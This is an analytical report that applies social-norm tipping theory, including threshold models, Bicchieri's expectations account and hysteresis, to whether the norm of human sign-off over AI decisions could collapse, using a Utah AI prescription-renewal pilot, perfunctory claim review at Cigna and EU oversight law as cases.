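# Social tipping points and the norm of human authority over AI

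## What would it mean for a norm of human authority over AI to tip?

Social norms are informal rules that people in a group follow partly because they expect one another to follow them. Some norms last for years and then collapse quickly. A norm reaches its tipping point when enough people have abandoned it that further abandonment becomes self-sustaining. The idea began with studies of American neighbourhoods, and social scientists have since applied it to changes such as the decline of smoking in public places. It is also relevant to what this report calls the human-authority norm, the shared rule that a person, not an AI system, should have the final say over consequential decisions. The spread of AI has put this norm under strain.

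In Utah, for example, patients have been able since January 2026 to ask Doctronic, an AI chatbot, to renew prescriptions for medicines they already take. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for AI companies, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner must still authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is human sign-off, in which a person approves an automated recommendation before it takes effect.

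Under the plan, doctors will stop signing off on renewals one category of medicine at a time. Fortune (2026) reported that once a doctor has reviewed the first 250 renewals in a category, the AI may process the rest independently, and the company samples 10% of them for safety. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a slower handover, in which doctors also review the next 1,000 requests after the system has acted on them. The numbers so far are small, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September.

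Suppose a doctor at an ordinary clinic reads every prescription renewal before it goes out. As long as her colleagues expect sign-off, anyone who lets software send prescriptions unread has to justify it to a pharmacist, a licensing board or a patient's lawyer. Once they stop expecting it, even if the software is the same, she has to explain why her patients wait a day for something the clinic down the road does in a minute.

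In Utah the old expectation is still strong. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board, who had learned of the programme from the news, asked in March for a halt, and the American Medical Association warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to Perrone. The state could waive the law quickly, but it had no similar power over what doctors expect of each other.

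### Using AI, approving it unread, and handing it the decision

People often run together three arrangements that affect the norm very differently.

In the first, a person uses AI as a tool. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said of the pilot's first phase, "The AI is still doing all the work". The doctor keeps authority, though, because the doctor can still say no. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. The human-authority norm is intact as long as a person weighs the result and can refuse it, however much of the work the software does.

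In the second, a person approves the output without checking it. This is hard to detect, because a doctor who agrees with a system 100% of the time may be supervising an excellent system or may be approving everything unread. Doctors queried 9% of the Utah recommendations, which is evidence that somebody was reading them, though only modest evidence, since the second physician thought most of the queries unnecessary. Unchecked approval breaks the norm, but colleagues who see only the signatures will go on believing that everyone checks.

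In the third arrangement, delegation, the AI system makes the decision and no person approves it. Utah's later phases are delegation even though doctors will still review a sample of cases, because they will do so after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. People arguably keep authority at a higher level, since state officials monitor the pilot and can require changes to it. That gives them a kind of final say over the programme, but not over any one prescription. Whether this satisfies the norm depends on which decisions count as consequential. Renewing a cholesterol drug for a stable patient may not count. But Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines also includes blood thinners. The head of the licensing board told Perrone that these become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

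So we can't learn much about the norm just from a steep rise in the use of AI. We need to know how often people approve an AI's actions without looking at them, and how often nobody approves them at all.

### What the terms mean

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which is roughly a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and think that people ought to. To apply the definition, suppose the doctor learned that most of her colleagues had stopped reading renewals and that nobody minded. If she would then stop too, she was following a social norm. If she would carry on because she thinks it wrong to send a prescription unread, she is following a moral norm. If she reads them without ever having thought about it, she has a habit.

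A convention is a pattern that people want to follow as long as others do, because they benefit from matching others. Clinics and pharmacies that send prescriptions in the same electronic format have a convention. Nobody is tempted to use a private format or thinks the shared one is morally superior. Reading renewals, by contrast, takes time that a doctor might prefer to spend on something else. Most tipping models deal with conventions, as Andrighetto and Vriens point out, so their results may not carry over to a rule that is a burden to follow.

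Doctors will also differ in how many of their colleagues must drop a rule before they do. One might stop reading renewals when a tenth of her colleagues have stopped, another when half have, and a third only when nearly all have. The share of others who must abandon a norm before a person does too is that person's individual threshold. (*Modelling social norms* sets out the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, which is built on these thresholds.) Suppose that four doctors in a practice of forty stop, and that four is enough for a fifth to stop, five for a sixth, and so on. That practice has passed its tipping point. If the fifth doctor had needed to see ten others stop first, no one would have followed the first four.

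Andrighetto and Vriens put the tipping point below a majority, at the share of people deviating from the norm where everyone else's sense of what is acceptable suddenly shifts. On their account, most people who change their behavior after that point do so because their expectations of other people have changed, even though their own views about what is right have not.

*Tipping point* (2022), from Making Science Public, quotes Egbert van Nes and colleagues, who would reserve the term for cases where accelerating change, driven by positive feedback, carries a system to a new state. If a legislature abolished sign-off and every clinic dropped it the next morning, that fast change would not be a tipping point, because no clinic would have dropped sign-off because the others had.

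A committed minority is a set of people who follow an alternative to the established behaviour whatever others do. Examples would be a few telehealth firms that delegated renewals regardless of what other clinics thought, or a few doctors who kept reading every file after the rest of their profession had stopped. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that can overturn the established behaviour.

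The last term, hysteresis, comes from physics and means that undoing a change takes more than reversing the condition that caused it. A model of crime in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* shows this pattern. As the rate of desperation in the simulated population rises from 0 to 0.03, the population stays on the less violent of two paths. But a population that starts out violent remains fully violent for a long time as the rate falls from 0.03 to 0. Two equally deprived communities can therefore have very different levels of violence because of how violent each was at the start.

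Human sign-off could show this kind of hysteresis. Suppose clinics stopped having doctors review renewals because it had become expensive compared with using the software. If reviews later became cheap again, the clinics might by then have no doctors assigned to the job, and their patients would be used to an answer within a minute. But hysteresis protects whichever practice is already in place, which at present is human sign-off. In the simulations of *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, an established norm persists for very long periods even when it no longer serves a purpose. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, which studies low-carbon technology, suggests that a large and fast enough intervention can sometimes stop a change even after it passes the tipping point, before infrastructure,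 standards and regulation have formed around the new state.

### From neighbourhoods to AI

The phrase "tipping point" has an ugly history as a term for white flight. In *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957), the political scientist Morton Grodzins described white residents who would put up with a few Black neighbours but began to move out once the Black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a critical level, which he called the "tip point". Estate agents, who profited from the turnover, already talked among themselves of "tipping a building". Grodzins observed that the point varied from place to place, that community organisation could raise it, and that once a neighbourhood had begun to tip, the change rarely stopped or reversed. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* documents that newspapers had used the phrase literally since at least 1894, and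 that by 1959 they and the law reviews were using it for white flight. Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller then spread its use to almost everything.

The economist Thomas Schelling turned the observation into a theory in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He credited Grodzins and extended the analysis to jobs, schools, clubs and an ice cream parlour that "tipped" to teenagers and lost its other customers. Two of his results bear on sign-off.

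The tipping point need not be near the typical person's tolerance. Grodzins had cited 20% as a common estimate of the share of Black neighbours that white residents in some eastern cities would accept, but Schelling found no reason for anything dramatic to happen at 20%. The tipping point depends on how tolerance varies across the whole population, including its least tolerant members. By the same logic, a survey of how much delegation to AI the average doctor would accept could miss the tipping point by a wide margin.

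The other is that people may act on a forecast. Schelling described a neighbourhood of about 700 houses in which the third sale to a Black family convinced everyone that the area was going to become mixed. A year later Black families had bought 40 houses, and two years after that their share had passed half. Residents who expect a change and stand to lose by leaving late can leave early, which helps bring the change about.

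Economists still disagree about how well the theory fits its original case, neighbourhood segregation. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* used census data from 1970 to 2000 and found tipping-like behaviour in white population flows in most American cities, at minority shares of between 5% and 20%. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested Schelling's model on census data from the same three decades and concluded that it largely failed. This disagreement, over a case with decades of data, is a reason not to assume that a norm about AI has a tipping point.

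Interest in whether the norm of human authority over AI has a tipping point comes partly from research on how people might lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in those roles, that need fades, and firms and governments that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors. The paper argues that this could eventually lead to a permanent loss of human influence.

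Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight and cultural norms in favour of human influence among the possible defences, but they expect these to work mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also warn that people might keep their formal authority while relying on AI for the substance of their decisions, which would be unchecked approval on the scale of a government. They leave to future research the question of where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

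*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual change, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Even if progress is steady, its effect on the norm of human authority could be abrupt. A norm with a tipping point might show hardly any visible change through years of mounting pressure and then collapse within a few months.

### Three routes to a sudden flip

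Whatever caused a flip, the share of renewals that a doctor approves would follow much the same pattern, staying flat for a long time and then falling. The causes would differ in what changed first.

The norm might tip because a large enough committed minority refuses to follow it. For example, some clinics start delegating decisions to AI and continue even though other clinics disapprove. The doctors who need to see the fewest others delegate before doing so themselves then join them, and their example leads more doctors to follow.

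Incentives might also tip the norm, without any rebels. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Perrone that he foresees doctors managing thousands more patients each by handing over routine tasks. If a doctor's review looks slower and more expensive by comparison each year, each doctor will need to see slightly fewer others drop it before she does too. For a long time nothing visible happens. Then one more small change in cost leaves the practice so finely balanced that a handful of departures sets off the rest. Lamberson and Page, whose terms *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare* explains, would call this a contextual tipping point, because the variable that crosses the threshold is a background condition. At a direct tipping point, the behaviour itself crosses the threshold, as when a committed minority grows large enough.

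The remaining way for the norm to tip is for people to learn what others already think, which requires no new rebels and no change in incentives. Suppose most doctors privately think that reading routine renewals is a waste of time, but each keeps quiet because they believe the others take it seriously. An anonymous survey, or one frank speech at a conference, could end the practice within weeks without changing anyone's opinion of it. Revealing private opinions can also work in the norm's favour, since people in a profession that had already delegated the work to AI might be hiding their unease about it.

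## What must people expect of one another for human sign-off to last?

Each route to a sudden flip changes what people believe about one another, so it helps to know which of those beliefs a norm depends on. Bicchieri explains this in *The Grammar of Society* (2006; first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*) and simplifies the account for fieldwork in *Norms in the Wild* (2016; first chapter, *Diagnosing Norms*).

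### When a rule is a social norm

Bicchieri starts from preferences, meaning what a person would choose, all things considered. This can differ from what the person likes. In her example, somebody who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A doctor may find prescription renewals tedious and still prefer to read them, because she believes that her colleagues read theirs and would think less of her if she didn't. Her preference is conditional if it would change if those beliefs did.

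The beliefs are empirical and normative expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think people should do, and a person can hold it while disagreeing with them.

Bicchieri's full definition of a social norm requires that people have this conditional preference, know that the rule exists, and know that it applies to the situation, here the renewal of a prescription. Enough people in the group must meet these conditions, but not everyone has to.

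Some people will follow the rule once both expectations are met, because they consider others' expectations legitimate. Other people will follow it only if they also believe that colleagues might reward or punish them, with anything from praise to ostracism. People also have different thresholds for following the rule.

A norm can therefore exist without people following it, if they would conform under the right conditions but think those conditions don't hold. People can also dodge a norm without breaking it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would then have to repay. A clinic could similarly reclassify renewals as clerical work, which nobody thinks the rule covers.

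Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why expectations matter. Two doctors who share a practice and its reputation could face such a dilemma. If both read their renewals, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both skip the reading, each gets 1. If only one skips, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each doctor therefore gets one unit more by skipping, whatever the other does.

A doctor who follows the norm ranks the outcomes differently. She likes it best when both read, then when both skip, then when she alone skips, and least when she alone reads. Suppose, for illustration, that these outcomes score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that she thinks the other doctor will read with probability *q*. Reading is then worth 3*q* to her, and skipping is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is 2 − *q*, so she reads if *q* is above one half. Other scores in the same order could change the threshold, but there would always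 be one. With no change in her values, she could settle into reading or skipping, depending on what she expects of her colleague.

### Testing for a norm

Bicchieri tests for a social norm by asking whether people would still follow the rule if their expectations of others changed, as in the case of the doctor whose colleagues stop reading renewals. Habits, moral convictions and what Bicchieri calls customs survive the change. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but they would wear them without that expectation. A descriptive norm, such as a fashion, does depend on expectations, but only empirical ones. People follow it because others do and they want to match, whether or not anyone thinks they should.

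The excuses people accept also help distinguish a social norm from a moral one. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that "nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, while a soldier who killed prisoners can't excuse himself by saying that his whole unit did it. If doctors would accept "nobody reads these" from a colleague, then reading renewals is a social norm for them, but if the excuse would appall them, the norm is closer to a moral one and much harder to tip.

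In a laboratory, researchers can run the test directly by changing what people expect and watching what they do. In the field they mostly have to rely on questionnaires, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*. A useful survey of doctors would ask what they do with renewals, what they think their colleagues do, what they think their colleagues approve of, and what they would do if those last two answers were different. Asking only whether they support human sign-off would reveal little, because general attitudes predict behaviour weakly. The hypothetical question can be hard to answer, because people often follow norms automatically. Someone who has always told the truth, for example, may not know how he would act among habitual liars.

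### When the two expectations conflict

A doctor may believe that her colleagues approve of careful reading but don't do it. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) studied this kind of conflict in *Do the Right Thing*, using the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with another who has no say. They shifted the dictators' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. When dictators' beliefs about what others did conflicted with their beliefs about what others thought right, the first belief predicted their choices. The second had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the first.

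Unlike doctors, participants in a dictator game don't answer to a licensing board, so the result probably understates the pull of normative expectations in medicine. But it suggests that endorsement of sign-off won't do much to keep doctors reading once they think their colleagues have stopped.

Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, followed the process over time. Their main experiment had 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student picked a charity, and student and charity each started with 100 tokens, worth $10. The student could give tokens to the charity, take tokens from it, or do neither. Separate surveys found that students considered taking inappropriate. Even so, 42% to 45% of participants took tokens in the first round, before seeing what anyone else did.

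The students then made the same choice 19 more times, in fixed groups of two or four. Students who learned nothing about the rest of their group barely changed their behaviour. Those who could see what the others had done took an average of 21.9 more tokens from the charity than in the opening round. Bad examples drove the decline, as a student's donation fell by about 0.24 tokens for each token that the others had taken on average in the previous round, while seeing others give had no significant effect.

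In a third version, students also saw whether the others had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. This small sign of common ground nearly stopped the erosion, and students took only 7.5 more tokens than at the start. They still copied the takers, but they copied the givers too. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed another treatment, with randomly assigned signals, to be sure that similarity, and not just the extra information, caused the difference.

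The students made anonymous choices about small sums, and only one person in each session received the payout from a decision. The asymmetry between good and bad examples is still worrying for sign-off. Doctors in a small practice, who know each other, may resemble the students who saw the baseball answers, while remote reviewers on a telehealth platform, who know each other only as names in a queue, may be closer to the strangers.

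In another experiment, the team found evidence that watching people take also makes taking seem less inappropriate. If seeing shortcuts has the same effect, it would weaken both kinds of expectation, and doctors who had seen enough shortcuts would eventually stop disapproving of them.

### What a reviewer has to believe

A person's reference network, in Bicchieri's term, consists of the people whose behaviour and judgement matter to that person's choices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that in a traditional household, a woman's mother-in-law can have more influence than anyone else on whether she breastfeeds her newborn. For a doctor who reviews an AI's recommendations, the network probably includes the other reviewers, whoever sets her workload, and the pharmacists and patients who rely on her signature. To keep reading the recommendations, she needs to believe roughly the following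 about these people.

- **Colleagues:** most of them read the files they sign, and they would think less of her if she didn't.
- **Superiors:** they want her to read, and will accept the delay. A manager who praises careful review but sets a target of 100 renewals an hour gives her good reason to doubt this.
- **The public:** patients and pharmacists take her signature to mean that she checked, and would feel cheated if they found out that she hadn't.

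Some doctors will need fewer of these beliefs than others. A doctor who accepts that patients are entitled to a real check may keep reading even if she wouldn't be punished for stopping, but one who reads only because she fears her employer will stop once she realises that nobody can tell whether she has read anything.

Usually nobody can tell whether a doctor read the AI's work carefully before signing, since the signature looks the same either way. Bicchieri observes that when behaviour is private, people often judge whether others comply with a norm by the visible consequences. For example, if couples break a norm against premarital sex but use contraception, there are few teenage pregnancies, and everyone goes on believing that the norm is in force. Similarly, if the AI rarely makes a harmful mistake, patients rarely come to harm, and doctors could appear to be reading carefully even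 when they aren't.

### Signing without reading

Sign-off can therefore become hollow in two ways. In the first, most doctors have stopped reading but each believes that the others still do, so empirical expectations are intact but false. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than other norms for this reason, and may collapse very quickly once the scale of the violations becomes public.

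People can also stop following the norm without any false beliefs about behaviour. Everyone sincerely says that a person should check the AI's work, but expects the others to approve it without reading it. A new reviewer is taught in training that human judgement matters, then sees a colleague approve a morning's queue too quickly to have read it. She still believes that others think she should read the work, but she no longer believes that they read it themselves. On Bicchieri's account, the norm still exists even though she and her colleagues aren't following it, because they would go back to reading if they thought the others had.

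In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for rejection and passed them to company doctors to sign. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, so they can't have read much. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The system was fairly simple software that compared diagnoses with approved tests and treatments, which suggests that a long queue and a button that approves in bulk are enough to produce perfunctory sign-off, even without advanced AI.

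The Utah pilot looks healthier, since the doctors there did question some of the AI's recommendations. But the pilot was new, and they knew the state and the press were watching. It would be more informative to know how often they questioned recommendations after several years of routine, especially if the software had improved and a careful reader found something wrong in only one file in a thousand.

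### What the law can supply

European law already requires human involvement in some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law, and for explicit consent. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token human gesture does not count, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank employee's signature on the final decision may therefore not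 be enough to meet the requirement for human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when these requirements would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

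Such laws can supply normative expectations. A reviewer with a legal duty to oversee an AI system can infer that legislators think she ought to check its output, and probably that much of the public agrees, but she can't infer whether her colleagues check theirs. *The Rules We Live By* opens with a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribery, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Similarly, drivers on a fast road know the speed limit but match the speed of the traffic.

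Enforcement could narrow the gap, but an inspector can check that a person signed far more easily than that the person thought about it. A clinic might get further by slipping a few deliberately faulty renewals into the queue and telling reviewers how many their colleagues caught, which would give them evidence of what the others do. But if the catch rate were poor, reviewers would learn that their colleagues often don't read the renewals carefully. The charity experiment suggests that even a high catch rate may have little effect among strangers.

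### Regret after choosing the AI

A reviewer who skips the check may regret breaking the rule if something goes wrong, and anticipating that regret may help keep her to it. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, studied a related choice, whether to seek help from an AI tool or a human expert. They asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm with a market analysis to write. The employee saw whether colleagues, or a superior, usually consulted a senior analyst or used an AI tool. The employee then did one or the other, and the client was disappointed. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much regret they would feel.

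Using the AI raised regret by 0.89 points, and going against the norm raised it by 0.25. The effect of using AI depended on the norm. It added 1.14 points of regret where consulting an analyst was the norm, but only about 0.6 where using AI was, so an AI-using norm roughly halved the added regret. People reported the least regret when they had asked the analyst while their colleagues used AI, which suggests that, at least in this story, those who kept consulting a human after their colleagues had switched had little regret to fear from a bad outcome.

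Whether the norm came from colleagues or a superior made no significant difference to regret. Kornowicz and colleagues had expected more regret with a superior, and the estimate was 0.16 points higher, but that difference could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.106). They suggest that the story may not have made the superior's status vivid enough. They also deliberately left out what either group approved of, which a boss is best placed to convey. The result is weak evidence that bosses and peers matter equally, and it doesn't show whose example would do most to weaken sign-off in a clinic.

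The employee in the story used AI as a tool and still wrote the report, so the experiment did not directly test delegation. Its findings on blame may be more relevant here. Participants blamed technology less than they blamed people, and when the employee had broken an AI norm by asking the analyst, they often blamed the analyst. If a human expert is useful partly as someone to blame, organisations have a reason to keep a doctor's signature on the form whether or not the doctor reads anything, and sign-off would then last without ensuring any human review.

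### How people abandon a norm

Bicchieri's account implies that arguments alone seldom end a norm. People first need a reason to change, which may come from discovering that a factual belief was wrong. A clinic might learn that the software makes fewer mistakes with renewals than its doctors do. But a clinic that acts on this on its own still faces colleagues and regulators who expect a doctor to check. Families who marry off their daughters young are in a similar position, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Telling them about the benefits of education isn't enough, because a family that waits may find its daughter harder to marry off.

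For people to abandon a norm, expectations have to change across the group. Bicchieri and Mercier argue that any change in expectations will alter compliance, and that a widespread change leads people to abandon the norm. The expectations of people in the reference network matter most, and these people need to change at about the same time, or those who go first will face the consequences alone. A public declaration or visible defection can coordinate the change.

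In *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri calls the first people to break a norm "trendsetters" and describes them as less attached to the norm than others and less worried about the risks of breaking it. Bicchieri and Funcke (2018) argue in *Norm Change* that both individual actions and the structure of the social network shape how norms emerge and change. Trendsetters don't change anyone's expectations if nobody is watching them. Unlike a committed minority, they may also give up if no one joins them.

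Doctronic fits the description fairly well. It has little attachment to the old routine, and Utah's waiver removed much of the legal risk of going first. But it is less well placed in the network to influence doctors. A family doctor may see a start-up's chatbot as a curiosity with no bearing on how doctors ought to behave. She would have much more reason to change her idea of what her colleagues do if the respected hospital across town let software send renewals without anyone reading them first, and said so.

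## How can a norm look stable and then collapse?

If that hospital dropped sign-off, the first doctors to copy it would be those already closest to stopping. How far the change spread after that would depend on how close the next doctors were to stopping, and then the ones after them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) turned this reasoning into a model that most later work on tipping builds on.

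Granovetter's model covers choices between two options, where the costs and benefits of each depend on how many other people choose it. His main illustration is a riot. The more people riot, the less likely the police are to arrest any one of them, so each person joins once the share of the crowd already rioting reaches their own threshold. An "instigator" has a threshold of zero and will riot alone. The model takes these thresholds as given and calculates how many people end up rioting.

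### A riot that ends with one broken window

Suppose 100 people are in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break the window, but nobody would follow, because everybody else would be waiting to see at least two people rioting. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters would fall from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

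The same arithmetic applies to 100 doctors in a hospital group who are deciding whether to stop reading prescription renewals. Sign-off could vanish from one hospital group and survive almost untouched in another whose doctors are nearly identical. Someone comparing the two groups would probably attribute the result to a difference in values or management, and would be wrong.

Chance alone can produce such differences. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. About 37% contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter.

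### The threshold curve

A graph shows where such a process will stop. The horizontal axis is the share of doctors who have stopped reading renewals. The height of the curve at each point is the share of doctors whose thresholds are at or below that level, which is the share who would be willing to stop once that many others had. Granovetter calls this *F*(*x*). If *r*(*t*) is the share who have stopped by round *t*, then the share in the next round is

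*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

Now draw a line from the bottom left corner at 45 degrees. On this line, the share of doctors willing to stop equals the share who have stopped, so nothing changes. Where the curve is above the line, more doctors are willing to stop than have done so, and the number rises. Where it is below, some of those who have stopped would rather go back to reading, and the number falls if they can. (Granovetter's rioters can't leave once they have joined, but a doctor can start reading again.)

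In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the curve stays one person above the line, so the riot grows until everyone has joined. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is higher lowers the curve to touch the line at 1, and the riot stops at one person.

Real thresholds are more likely to bunch around a middle value. If they follow a bell curve, *F* is S-shaped and can cross the line three times. With an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *F* crosses at about 1%, 14% and 100%.

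The crossings at 1% and 100% are stable. If a busy week pushes the share who have stopped from 1% to 4%, only about 2% are willing to stay stopped, so most of the others resume. The crossing at 14% is the tipping point. If 12% have stopped, only 10% are willing to stop, and the share falls back towards 1%. If 16% have stopped, 18% are willing to stop, and the share climbs until nobody is reading. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that a crossing is stable if the curve comes down through the line from above, and unstable otherwise.

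The three routes to a sudden flip look different on this graph. A committed minority can push the share of doctors who have stopped past 14% without changing anyone else's threshold. A change in incentives moves the curve by gradually lowering thresholds, and the exposure of hidden views can lower them overnight. If doctors learn that many colleagues had already stopped in secret, the curve can stay where it is while their estimate of how many have stopped jumps along the horizontal axis.

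### A small change in spread

Granovetter's other example shows how a gradual change can have an abrupt result. He imagined 100 people whose thresholds formed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. As the spread increased, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a spread of about 12.2. At much wider spreads, the number fell towards 50 because more people had thresholds too high for the crowd to reach.

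The curve shows why the jump happens. A wider spread means more people have very low thresholds, even though the average person is no keener to riot. As the spread goes from 10 to 12, the lower stable crossing rises from about 1 to 4, while the tipping point falls from about 14 to 9. At a spread of 12.2, the two meet at about 6 and disappear. At wider spreads, the curve stays above the line until close to 100.

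A hospital group that counted how many of its doctors had stopped reading would see one, then four, then six. These counts would not show that the tipping point had been falling toward them. Granovetter thought nobody would identify a cause this slight, because it would seem so out of proportion to its effect. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on tipping, likewise concludes from his model that outcomes can change discontinuously with no change in average preferences.

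Even when nothing remains to stop a collapse, it can start slowly. With a spread of 12.5, just past the critical value, Granovetter's equation gives about 5 people who have joined after five rounds, 8 after ten and 14 after fifteen. An observer could reasonably describe the change up to that point as a slow drift, but the next four rounds bring the total to 19, 31, 68 and 100.

Real groups won't behave this neatly. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) shows that in a finite population, chance variation in people's thresholds makes the transition less sharp. Wiedermann and colleagues object to the bell curve because it usually predicts that either nobody or everybody will act, whereas some people would never join however many others did. They divide a population of *N* into *A* people who certainly act, *C* who might, and the rest, who never will.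 The number acting in the next round is *A* + *C* × *F*(*R*), where *R* is the number acting now. In this version, if sign-off collapsed, some doctors would still read every file.

Wiedermann and colleagues also note that thresholds are hard to measure, so most uses of the model have been illustrative. According to a VoxEU summary of work by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, a threshold model did well at predicting which groups would abandon an outdated norm in the laboratory, where experimenters can set the incentives. Nobody has comparable measurements for doctors and sign-off, so we can use the numbers here to illustrate how a collapse might work, but not to estimate how close one is.

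### Why restoring the old conditions may not restore the norm

The same curve produces hysteresis. In the hospital group with an average threshold of 25% and a spread of 10 points, about 1% of doctors have stopped reading. As reading gradually becomes more burdensome relative to relying on the software, every doctor's threshold falls. When the average threshold reaches 22%, still only about 3% have stopped. At a little over 21%, the lower crossing disappears and nearly everyone stops.

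The hospital group now makes reading easy again, and the average threshold returns to 25%. Almost nobody resumes, because a doctor who would have kept reading as long as fewer than a quarter of her colleagues had stopped now sees that all of them have. For the norm to recover by itself, the average threshold would have to rise to about 79%. Enough doctors would then read even when nearly all their colleagues didn't to start a cascade back to reading. Between 21% and 79%, the same doctors with the same incentives could be either mostly reading or mostly not, depending on where they started.

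The doctors can be stuck even if the hospital has kept its reviewers and their skills have not decayed, though losing either would make recovery even harder. They are stuck because each is responding to the others. In principle, they could escape by all resuming at once, without any further change in incentives.

Hysteresis occurs only if the curve is somewhere steeper than the 45-degree line, so that each additional 1% of doctors who stop makes more than another 1% willing to stop. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, this requires a spread below about 40 points. With a wider spread, the curve and the line cross just once, and the number of doctors who had stopped would rise and fall smoothly as reading became more or less burdensome.

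Boudourides (2026), in *Collective Hysteresis and Multistability in Threshold Networks*, proves a version of this condition for networks, starting from a model of birds joining the dawn chorus. In that model, the active share *x* changes at the rate

−*x* + *F*(*αu* + *βx*),

where *u* is an outside stimulus, *α* is how sensitive the birds are to it, and *β* is how strongly they respond to one another. If *β* multiplied by the greatest density of thresholds is less than one, there is a single equilibrium, and the group returns to it from any starting point. Above that level, there can be two stable states under the same stimulus. Applied to sign-off, this means that cost pressure on doctors who pay little attention to each other should wear the norm away gradually. A sudden and lasting collapse is more likely among doctors who watch each other closely.

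### Long calm and local custom

A norm can also tip without any drift in thresholds. *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by the economist Peyton Young, models people who play a coordination game repeatedly. They choose the best reply based on incomplete information about other people's past choices, and occasionally they make mistakes. If mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one particular convention over the long run. But it can leave a convention when enough mistakes occur close together by chance.

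Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, argues that individual variation is probably a more important source of change than preachers and radicals, because people who happen to deviate in the same direction can tip a society without coordinating. In his model, lopsided arrangements are easier to dislodge than ones that suit everybody moderately well, since a few deviations can persuade the most dissatisfied group to try something else. Sign-off could be lopsided if doctors carried the whole burden of reading while patients and hospitals got the benefit. But Young models every arrangement as a matter of coordination, and a doctor can stop reading without anyone else's agreement.

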